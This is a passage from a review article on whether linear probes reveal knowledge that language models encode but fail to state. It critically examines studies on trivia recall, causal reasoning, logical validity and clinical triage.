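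There is good evidence that models use these directions for simple statements, since adding the direction makes a model label a false statement "TRUE". It is less clear that the direction represents truth rather than likelihood. The claim that the model can't report what the probe finds has the weakest support. In the experiments that checked, the model's answers often became as accurate as the probe's after it was given example questions in the prompt or a little extra training, and confident contradictions were common on only one dataset.

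Poulis and colleagues found that a truth direction for arithmetic statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" appears only in later layers, and that probes generalise much worse when checking a statement takes several steps. Anyone claiming that a model's activations contain the truth about a question therefore has to specify the kind of question, the layer and the prompt.

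## Facts that a model encodes but almost never generates

The truth probes in the previous section mostly judged statements that researchers had written. A stronger claim is that a model can encode the answer to a question and still never produce it, even in a thousand attempts. To test this claim, researchers have to probe both the answers a model generates and the correct answers it doesn't generate, and compare them.

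### The word that decides the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models from the Mistral and Llama 3 families answer questions from ten datasets in free text. They labelled each response right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label. They probed the activations at what they called the exact answer tokens, the words that determine whether a response is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". Earlier researchers had typically probed the last token of a response.

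On trivia questions, probes of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the exact answer token. The best AUROC from a score based on the model's outputs was 0.75. The probe's lead was much smaller for the Llama model, at 0.83 against 0.79.

Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred mainly between datasets that call for similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. A probe trained on one dataset often did better than chance on another, but little of its score was left after the researchers subtracted what the outputs alone could achieve. Their scoring also favored the probes, because a probe got credit even if it ranked answers backwards, so no transfer score could fall below 0.5. They concluded that models have several skill-specific signals of truthfulness rather than one general signal. Marks and Tegmark's truth directions did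 carry over between subjects, but those probes were tested on short, simple statements, not a model's own answers to varied tasks.

To study errors, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and sorted the questions by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to predict the pattern from a single response.

| Pattern over 30 answers | Probe AUROC, four models |
|---|---|
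| Refuses at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Correct at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Gives one right and one wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

The probes easily detected when a model was guessing at random, but were poor at detecting when it kept making the same mistake. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation. They argue that some false answers come from strong but misleading associations in the training data, and that a model produces these answers by much the same internal process as a correct recollection. On this account, hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on something it has stored, so a probe will miss a mistake the model has learned well.

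Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among the 30 answers. On questions where the model sometimes gave the right answer but showed no preference for it, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. But the probe could choose only from answers the model had produced, so it could not help when none of them was right.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

A probe that predicts errors may be detecting only that the model is unsure, and a model can be unsure of a wrong answer without having any idea of the right one. In 2025, a team from the Technion, a university in Israel, and Google Research, which included several of the same people, proposed a definition of knowledge that avoids this problem. It compares competing answers to the same question:

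K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–incorrect pairs)

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Prince and the Pauper*. The candidates are two correct answers, Mark Twain and his real name, Samuel Clemens, and three incorrect ones. These scores are invented:

| Candidate | Correct | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Dickens | no | 0.40 | 0.50 |
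| Mark Twain | yes | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Oscar Wilde | no | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Robert Louis Stevenson | no | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Samuel Clemens | yes | 0.01 | 0.40 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers, Twain and Clemens, with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs, and K is the fraction in which the correct answer ranks higher. By output probability, Twain outranks Wilde and Stevenson, and Clemens outranks none of the wrong answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By probe score, Twain outranks all three wrong answers and Clemens outranks two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The researchers say a model fully knows the answer only if K is 1. They say it has hidden knowledge if K is significantly higher with an internal score than with an external one, which uses only the model's outputs.

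K is effectively an AUROC for the answers to a single question, so a model's general tendency to rate every answer as correct can't lower it.

The team compared the probe with three external scores. The first was the probability that the model would generate the answer, which is the product of the answer's token probabilities. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, that is 0.4. The second was the same probability corrected for length, here √0.4, or about 0.63. The third, called P(True), was the probability the model assigned to "correct" when the researchers showed it the question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct.

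The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had processed the question and the answer. The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model could answer, using one correct and one wrong answer that the model had produced for each. If they had included questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer instead of which answer was right.

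Researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The team chose these relations because their answers are hard to guess and unambiguous. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples, and used another language model to grade them. The reference answer was missing for 64% of the questions, so they added it to those lists.

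The probe's K was higher than any external score's in all twelve combinations of model and relation. On average it was 40% higher than the best external score's, which is the relative difference between 0.70 and 0.50. The gap varied widely between models, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

The team also checked whether the probe could have succeeded by learning facts or wording from its training set. On a balanced test, classifiers trained on the text alone or on the model's input embeddings scored about 50%, which is chance, while the probe scored 64%. This is good evidence that the probe was using information the model had computed, though 64% is modest.

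One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. P(True) rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally, at 0.980. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" (0.465) and "Volvo" (0.080), above all four incorrect ones. The team's definition of full knowledge requires only this ranking, so Gemma fully knew the answer, even though the probe would have rejected every candidate if used as a classifier with a threshold of 0.5.

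### Why more samples don't help

For an average of 7.2% of questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every incorrect one.

This limits a common way of improving answers, which is to sample many and pick the best. If a model has probability p of producing a correct answer in one attempt, its chance of producing at least one in n attempts is

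1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.01 probability of being correct, 1,000 attempts are almost certain to include a correct answer. If the probability is 0.00001, the chance falls to about 1%, and no method of choosing among the samples can help when none of them is correct.

Averaged over the three models, taking the most likely answer gave 21.2% accuracy. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%, so for more than half of the questions the samples contained no correct answer. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

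They read this last figure as evidence of an obstacle in generation, since the probe would often have picked the right answer if the model had produced it. But the same figure also shows that the hidden knowledge is limited. Every list now contained a correct answer, and the probe still ranked a wrong one first about two-thirds of the time, so it also failed on most of the questions that the models got wrong.

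The researchers suggest that training a text predictor to be an assistant may concentrate probability on a single answer and make other plausible answers very unlikely. They didn't test this.

### Recognition without recall

The results above might show only that models, like people, can recognise more than they can recall. Someone who can't remember a name, for example, may still pick it out of a list.

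This objection has little force against the 40% gap, because the best external score was always P(True), which also judges a supplied answer, so both methods test recognition. The probe did benefit from training on 2,000 questions, and Liu and colleagues had removed a similar lead on two of three datasets by fine-tuning the model. A fairer test would give the model the same examples before asking it to judge.

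The 7.2% figure, by contrast, compares judging with producing, and "recognition without recall" describes it accurately. Some of this recognition is available without a probe, since in every setting P(True) ranked answers better than the probability of generating them did.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how a gap develops between confirming a fact and stating it. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, testing them throughout. The models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it. When the researchers continued training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. The gap also appears in stronger commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT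 5.4 gave the correct final score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues also found a reason not to equate recognition with knowledge. When they retrained the models on a changed version of a fact, the models began to state the new answer, but many still confirmed the old one, having become familiar with two incompatible answers. They would have appeared to know the old answer on a test that paired it only with an unfamiliar one.

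Familiarity alone can't explain everything, however. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose entire training corpus is public, so they could check which facts the models had encountered. For rare facts, a linear probe on the activations scored 84%, but the models' own answers scored only 54%. The questions were multiple-choice, so the right answer was among the options, and the models often didn't choose it. The two percentages measure different things, so their difference isn't a count of hidden facts.

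Because the training data was public, Ye and colleagues could also test the probe on facts the model had never seen, a control that the earlier studies lacked. A probe that had only learned what plausible answers look like should work on those facts too. In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the probe scored 71% on academic facts and 78% on web facts that were in the training data, but about 51% on events after the model's release. This gap probably overstates the effect, because the researchers discarded any question about new events that one of the models had answered correctly even once.

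### What the output scores already reveal

When a probe beats a model's answers, the model's output scores may still contain the information, which is lost only when the model turns those scores into words. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed. Half of the conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument it hadn't been trained on.

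Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no". With no training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But it was above zero for every conclusion, so the model always said "yes". When they fitted a higher cut-off on other types of argument, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe was barely better than the margin, at 0.989 against 0.980.

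Hidden knowledge should be absent on one task, in which the model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and judged whether a given end position was right. On long paths, both the probe (0.58) and the margin (0.54) scored close to chance. On short paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59, so some information did not reach the output.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their conclusion is convincing for yes/no judgments in which a model strongly favors one answer, but it doesn't explain the 40% gap. K doesn't depend on the threshold, and P(True) is computed from the output scores, so the 2025 comparison already accounted for this kind of bias. The tasks also differ, because the prompt for a logical argument contains everything the model needs, while answering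 a question about a record label depends on what the model has stored.

Villuri and colleagues also report a more troubling result for probes trained on freely generated answers, as Orgad and colleagues' were. A simple classifier that used ten features of the visible answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when both were tested on new data. The 2025 team's text classifiers had scored at chance, so text features are a less likely explanation for their results, although they didn't use the same ten features.

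In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found that a model's output scores can reveal much more than the word it chooses. They asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a particular object, such as a blue sphere, and trained linear probes on the scores for the first word of the reply. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the image contained. Probes given the scores of more words also recovered the object's material and size, which the question hadn't mentioned.

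Combining activations with output signals sometimes improves error detection. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that adding hidden states to output signals raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the AUROC rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, but the output signals alone already scored close to perfect there.

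### Recall as the bottleneck

If a model encodes a fact that it doesn't state, a different prompt may bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without using probes. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears, and as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it. Two questions followed the passage's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

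GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without step-by-step reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Larger models were mainly better at encoding. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model didn't encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a growing proportion of the remaining errors.

The definition of knowing a fact is stricter than the definition of encoding it, and this inflates the gap. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one or more of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, would get all four right only 66% of the time. But this strictness can't explain why some failures depend on the direction of the question. GPT-5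 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In multiple choice, the reverse questions were no harder than the others for any of the models, and they were easier for nine of the 13. The models could recognise the connection in either direction but had more trouble producing it in the direction they hadn't read.

Calderon and colleagues therefore suggest that a model may be able to state, in the right context, knowledge that seems accessible only through its internals. Reasoning before answering is one way to provide that context. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they didn't encode.

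Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared reasoning with repeated sampling. They took three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and counted how many questions each answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. One of their two datasets covered the same four relations as the 2025 study. Reasoning raised the count at every number of attempts, and the advantage often grew as attempts increased. If reasoning had only made likely answers more likely, repeated sampling without it should have caught up.

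The questions needed no deduction, so the researchers looked for another reason why reasoning helped. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised its accuracy on the four relations from 45.7% to 55.4%, which suggests that the extra tokens let the model do more computation. Most of the gain from reasoning also remained when the researchers turned reasoning off and gave the model a list of the related facts it had mentioned while reasoning. However, a false fact in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

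*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that, by default, models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning.

These results weaken the claim that a model can't report the facts a probe finds. The 2025 study showed that a model rarely states these facts when it answers immediately, but a model that reasons first can state many facts that it otherwise misses. Gekhman and colleagues counted correct answers and didn't identify which facts a probe would have ranked first, so their results don't show how many of the 7.2% reasoning would recover.

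## Causal questions on which the probe is right and the answer reverts to common sense

A model that fails to name a musician's record label may just be unable to recall it, but recall matters much less when the prompt contains the evidence for the answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked models about cause and effect in invented worlds, giving them evidence that contradicted common sense. A linear probe almost always recovered the answer the evidence supported, while the models' yes/no answers were right about half the time.

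### A world in which smoking prevents lung cancer

The questions come from CLADDER, a 2023 benchmark in which a short story precedes a yes/no question about causes. Some stories agree with common sense, and others contradict it, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5-7B answered "No" to the question about this story, but the probe returned "Yes", which was correct according to the story.

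Ding and Zhang paired each question about whether c causes e with one about whether e causes c, so the correct answer flips. They trained a logistic regression probe on the last-token activations from 80 commonsense pairs, then froze it and applied it to 80 anti-commonsense items. A probe that had learned real-world facts during training should fail on these items, because those facts point to the wrong answer.

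The nine models tested had 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' answers, taken as the more probable of "Yes" and "No", were right 35.0% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better than most smaller ones.

| Model | Probe | Yes/no answer | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
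| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the items, so the two models that always answered "yes" scored 47.5%.

Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.7% on commonsense stories and 50.0% on anti-commonsense ones, so its answers were close to uninformative on both. Ding and Zhang describe the wrong answers as a return to common sense. If that were the main cause, the models should do well on commonsense stories and score far below half on anti-commonsense ones.

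### What the probe may have learned

Ding and Zhang checked that the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. They write in the main text that they chose the layer using only commonsense items, but in an appendix they describe choosing it by accuracy on the anti-commonsense items. The discrepancy makes little difference, because probes at layers 8 and 16, fixed in advance, still scored at least 91.9% in every model.

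They also trained control probes on random labels, which scored 64–69% on average, about 30 to 36 points below the real probes. The control gave a question and its reversed version the same random label, so it tests whether a probe can memorise a label for each pair of things, but not whether it can detect the order in which the question names them. Order, a nuisance in Klein's terms, is the more worrying shortcut, because the answer in the real task changes when the question is reversed, and a probe could do well by learning which order goes with "yes".

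Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label partly coincides with question format. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem in probes for types of reasoning. When each type comes from its own dataset, the activations also reflect differences in vocabulary, prompt structure and formatting, and a probe may rely on those differences.

The probe's accuracy at different layers gives this suspicion some support. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 98.8% on commonsense items by layer 4 of 28, which is early for a judgement about what a story implies. Ding and Zhang also applied the layer-4 probe to CounterBench, a benchmark of causal questions about made-up things, and it scored 55.6% and 50.6% on the two sets. At layer 24 the scores were 84.4% and 91.3%, so later layers may contain something more general. But they picked layer 24 after seeing these results,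 and at layer 16 the scores were only 50.6% and 60.6%.

Rewording the questions has a similar effect. Ding and Zhang wrote five templates, including a passive version and a Chinese one. A new probe trained on each template scored at least 95% and still beat the model's answers by 26 to 46 points. When they applied a probe trained on one template to the other four, its accuracy averaged 67.2% and was sometimes at chance, so each wording seems to need its own direction.

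They built six families of harder items to separate causation from association. In one, c directly causes e. In another, a third factor causes both, as when hot weather increases ice-cream sales and drownings. Two families give identical observed frequencies and differ only in what happens when someone intervenes. On Qwen2.5-14B, the probe was right on all 24 items in every family.

The model's answers were also right on all of them. These items support the claim that the activations can encode causal direction, but they show no gap between the probe and the answer. Ding and Zhang also took the activations from the last layer, both here and in a repeat of the test on Mistral-7B, so the probe may have detected the answer the model was about to give. When they left the two families with matching frequencies out of the probe's training data, its accuracy on the direct-cause items in those families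 fell to 8.3%, while the model still answered all of them correctly.

They also ran the logit lens on intermediate layers, and its balanced accuracy was only 50.0–58.3%. They conclude that the probe detects information that the model's output layer can't yet turn into an answer. This conclusion doesn't follow if the output scores rank the answers correctly but all fall on the "yes" side. The small model that Villuri and colleagues studied had scores like this, and its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

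### Changing the form of the answer

Ding and Zhang kept the stories the same and changed how they asked for the answer. The correct response was always that c causes e.

| Question format | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Is c a "real" cause of e? | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Did c cause e? | 26.3% | 68.8% |
| Choose an arrow: c → e or e → c | 71.3% | 97.5% |
| The same choice, labelled A and B | 98.8% | 100% |

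So both models can report the direction when asked to choose between two arrows. A preference for "A" could have raised the score, since the correct arrow was always option A where Ding and Zhang describe the format in detail. But that preference can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B model chose the correct option A less than 40% of the time when offered "A. Yes, c causes e" and "B. No, c does not cause e".

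The low scores at the top of the table may partly reflect how the models interpreted the question. A model that has read a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer can reasonably deny that smoking is a "real" cause of this effect. The researchers also rewrote each model's own correct A/B answer as a sentence, gave it back to the model, and then asked the "real cause" question. Qwen2.5-7B still said "yes" only 11.3% of the time, and the 14B model 20.0%. The prompt already contained the causal direction, so the models can't have failed for lack of access to it.

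Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised the 7B model's score on this question from 11.3% to 78.7%. Ding and Zhang attribute the gain to a general rule in the examples. Since the correct answer was always "yes", the model may have just agreed more often rather than learned to follow the story.

### Three interventions at the last layer

To test whether Qwen2.5-7B uses the causal direction it encodes, Ding and Zhang changed its activations at layer 27, the last block, although the probe had done best at layer 8. For each commonsense pair, they subtracted the activation for the reversed question from the activation for the original, then used the direction along which these differences were largest, rather than the probe's weights.

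**Removing the direction.** They measured how far apart the model's next-token predictions were for a question and its reversed version, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(token) × log[p(token) / q(token)]

p and q are the two sets of probabilities. The divergence is 0 if they are identical. If one gives "yes" 64% and "no" 36%, and the other gives the reverse, it is 0.16. Across 30 commonsense pairs the average divergence was 0.172, and ablating the direction cut it by 96.3%. Ablating a random direction changed it by 0.7%, and ablating a direction computed from nonsense stories cut it by 31.7%.

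This shows that the model's predictions for the two questions differ mainly along this direction. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the researchers chose the direction along which the paired activations differ most and removed it just before the output layer. The measure also doesn't account for which of the two predictions is correct. LEACE, a method that erases all the information about the label that a linear probe could use, reduced the divergence by only 21.6%, so much of the difference between the paired predictions seems to be something other than the label.

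The activations' values along the direction averaged 26.25 for commonsense items and 24.09 for anti-commonsense items, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Setting the value for every anti-commonsense item to the commonsense average changed answer accuracy from 50.0% to 51.2%. Setting it two standard deviations beyond that average gave an accuracy of 48.7%.

With 80 items, this experiment couldn't reliably detect a change of less than about ten points. The swap also changed the value only slightly, because the two kinds of story already had similar values, so there was no clear reason to expect it to flip an answer. Ding and Zhang's method section describes a more informative swap, which inserts the value from the reversed question, but they report no condition that uses it.

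The last test used 42 anti-commonsense items that the model had answered wrongly. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the last token with one from a commonsense item that the model had answered correctly, usually one with the same causal structure. This corrected 24 of the 42 errors (57.1%). An activation from a random item corrected 13 (31.0%), and adding the average difference between the two groups corrected 8 (19.0%).

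After the last block, the model only normalises the activation and applies the output layer, so copying the donor's last-token activation at that point makes the patched model give the donor's answer. An error counts as corrected when that answer is also correct for the new question, which should happen about half the time for yes/no questions. Ding and Zhang read the result as evidence that the copied activation is enough to correct more than half of the errors, but its 95% interval, 42.9% to 71.4%, includes half. Random donors probably did worse because the model leans towards "yes" and most of its errors were on questions whose answer was "no".

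The interventions seem to conflict because each measures something different. Ablation removed most of the difference between two predictions, moving one value barely altered the activations, and patching replaced the model's answer with another item's. None of them shows that the model uses, or could use, the answer the probe found in the model's activations. A stronger test would patch a middle layer using an activation from the same story, such as one from a run where the model chose the correct arrow. Later layers would then have to turn that information into a "yes" or "no".

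### Logical validity

Villuri and colleagues found what looked like the same result with logical arguments. The probe was nearly always right, while the model answered "yes" to everything. Their design deals better with the shortcuts that weaken the causal result. They wrote out each of 30 proof patterns in 20 subject areas, and usually made a conclusion invalid by adding or removing a negation. They trained the probe on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern.

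In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe's AUROC was no more than 0.60 through layer 4 and reached about 0.95 by layer 16. If the model computes a judgement, the AUROC should rise gradually like this. The causal probe, by contrast, was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4.

A probe might succeed by detecting that a conclusion sounds plausible. To test for this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, and the probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. When the invalid conclusion only reversed who did what, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the model computes something about whether the premises support the conclusion, but much of the 0.962 score comes from the conclusion alone.

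Plausibility also leads the models to answer some logical questions incorrectly. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) varied validity and plausibility independently across 1,280 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and found that models represent the two properties along similar directions.

When a model's yes/no answers are uninformative, Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin between the "yes" and "no" scores. If the margin ranks the cases well, the output contains the information and only the threshold is wrong. If only the probe ranks them well, the activations contain information that the output layer lacks. If neither does, the activations contain nothing a linear probe can recover. Ding and Zhang don't report how well the margin ranks their items, so a badly placed threshold could explain much of their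 gap. They have released the yes/no probabilities for each item, which would let others check.

The threshold explained most of the failures in the logic task. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, answer labels and order of options across five models. In the 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as "yes" and "no", accuracy fell steadily as the margins moved away from the threshold (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the ranking of the cases changed much less. Arbitrary labels caused a different failure, which changing the threshold cannot fix. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin of the 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of options, meaning it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards.

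Some hidden information remained after these corrections. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and a probe trained on other proof patterns recovered the correct verdict for 63.4% of those 82.

Villuri and colleagues also negated the question, which lowered the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 38%. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) finds that probes can also fail on negated questions and offers a partial remedy. It compares activations for the same input under different instructions to identify a small set of directions that mostly reflect how the model has to express its judgement. Removing their contribution raised a probe's AUROC on negated questions from 0.504 to 0.827 when the probe judged whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 when it judged whether a response is safe. A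 similar correction might help the causal probes that fail on a new template, though nobody has reported trying it.

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a larger base model, with 9 billion parameters, answered "yes" to nearly every short problem, while a probe recovered the correct answers with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Copying late activations from the original version of a problem into an equivalent version often restored the original answer, but as with Ding and Zhang's patching, the copied activations may simply have carried that answer over. On equivalent versions, the probe's AUROC at layer 26 fell from 0.98 at size 16 to 0.75 at size 64 and 0.54 at size 256. The linear probe therefore found almost no unexpressed knowledge at that layer on the largest problems, though the answer may have been present elsewhere or in a nonlinear form.

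## Clinical questions: accurate probes, missed emergencies and unstated grades of evidence

Researchers generated most of the logic and causality problems from templates, which let them control what a probe could pick up. They have less control over clinical cases, where errors can harm patients. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied triage, or deciding which patients need urgent attention. Their linear probe separated dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly, but the model itself seemed to miss more than half of the dangerous ones. They then tried four ways of correcting these misses by editing a model's internal state.

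### The triage test

The test used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, covering 18 kinds of hazard such as anaphylaxis, drug interactions and overdoses in children. The other 200 were real messages, stripped of identifying details, from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled each case as hazardous or benign.

The researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B that a care coordinator had shared a patient's message, and asked it to identify any hazard and recommend an action. A program counted a hazard as caught if the model's free-text reply contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor".

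| Source | Hazards | Caught | Benign cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 62 | 68 | 22 |
| Real messages | 12 | 3 | 188 | 18 |
| All | 144 | 65 | 256 | 40 |

At each of the model's 28 layers, Basu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the input tokens and trained a logistic regression probe on the averages to predict the physicians' label. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the cases and testing on the rest, rotating until every case had been tested. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982.

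### What the 53-point gap compares

Qwen caught 65 of 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. Basu and colleagues subtract this from the probe's AUROC of 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does. But the two measures are not comparable, because sensitivity, unlike AUROC, counts only hazards and depends on how readily a model flags a case. A model that called every case a hazard would have a sensitivity of 100%, and the same subtraction would give a gap of −1.8 points.

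Qwen's answers can be compared with the probe by AUROC. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, this is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of benign cases it does not flag. Qwen's sensitivity was 45.1% and its specificity 84.4%, so its AUROC was 0.65, against 0.98 for the probe. The probe was right on 96.3% of cases and Qwen on 70.3%.

Even this gap is an overestimate, because the program that scored the replies missed many warnings. The prompt addressed a care coordinator, so a natural reply was "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which wasn't on the program's list of phrases. With a refined list, Qwen caught 105 of the 144 hazards, or 73%, and the researchers' own version of the gap fell from 53 points to 25. So for about half of the 79 hazards that Qwen appeared to miss, it had probably recommended action in other words.

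### Source and vocabulary

Hazards made up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe could exploit this by learning to recognise who wrote the text. Suppose a classifier called every physician-written case a hazard and every real message benign. It would be right about 132 of the 144 hazards and 188 of the 256 benign cases:

AUROC = (132/144 + 188/256) / 2 = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 = 0.83

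This classifier would outperform Qwen's answers as first scored without using any medical information.

Basu and colleagues report the model's answers separately for each source, but they give the probe's score only for all 400 cases together. That score still limits how much the source can explain. The cases form 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign case. At 0.982, the probe ranked about 660 pairs the wrong way round. In 11,232 pairs both cases come from the same source, so recognising the source doesn't help. If all 660 errors fell among these pairs, the probe would still have ranked 94% of them correctly. (Averaging the AUROC over the five rounds of cross-validation, instead of computing it once, would change this figure slightly.)

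So the probe did more than recognise the source. By the same calculation, its AUROC was at least about 0.92 among the physician-written cases, but it could be as low as 0.70 among the real messages, which are closer to what a deployed system would read. Any estimate for the real messages would be rough because they include only 12 hazards.

Vocabulary is harder to rule out as an explanation. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little or no processing. Averaging over all the tokens discards their order, so a probe there is close to a classifier that counts words. If hazard cases tend to mention overdoses or swelling and benign ones tend to mention appointments, counting words would be enough to tell them apart. The logic probe of Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, was poor in the early layers. Basu and colleagues don't report a classifier trained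 on the text alone, which would show how much of the 0.982 depends on the language model.

### Four attempts at repair

Three of the four attempts used Qwen. The other used Steerling-8B, a concept bottleneck model, which routes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can overwrite. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with catching that type of hazard and set them to a fixed value.

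For one of those, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of many features, only some of which are active at a time. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to their average level in hazards the model had caught.

The last two attempts were forms of steering, though the researchers call one of them activation patching. They subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for caught hazards and added a multiple of the difference at the last token, at layer 22 in one experiment and layer 23 in the other. They call the layer 23 vector a truthfulness separator.

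| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
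| Qwen: layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
| Qwen: layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

(The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases.)

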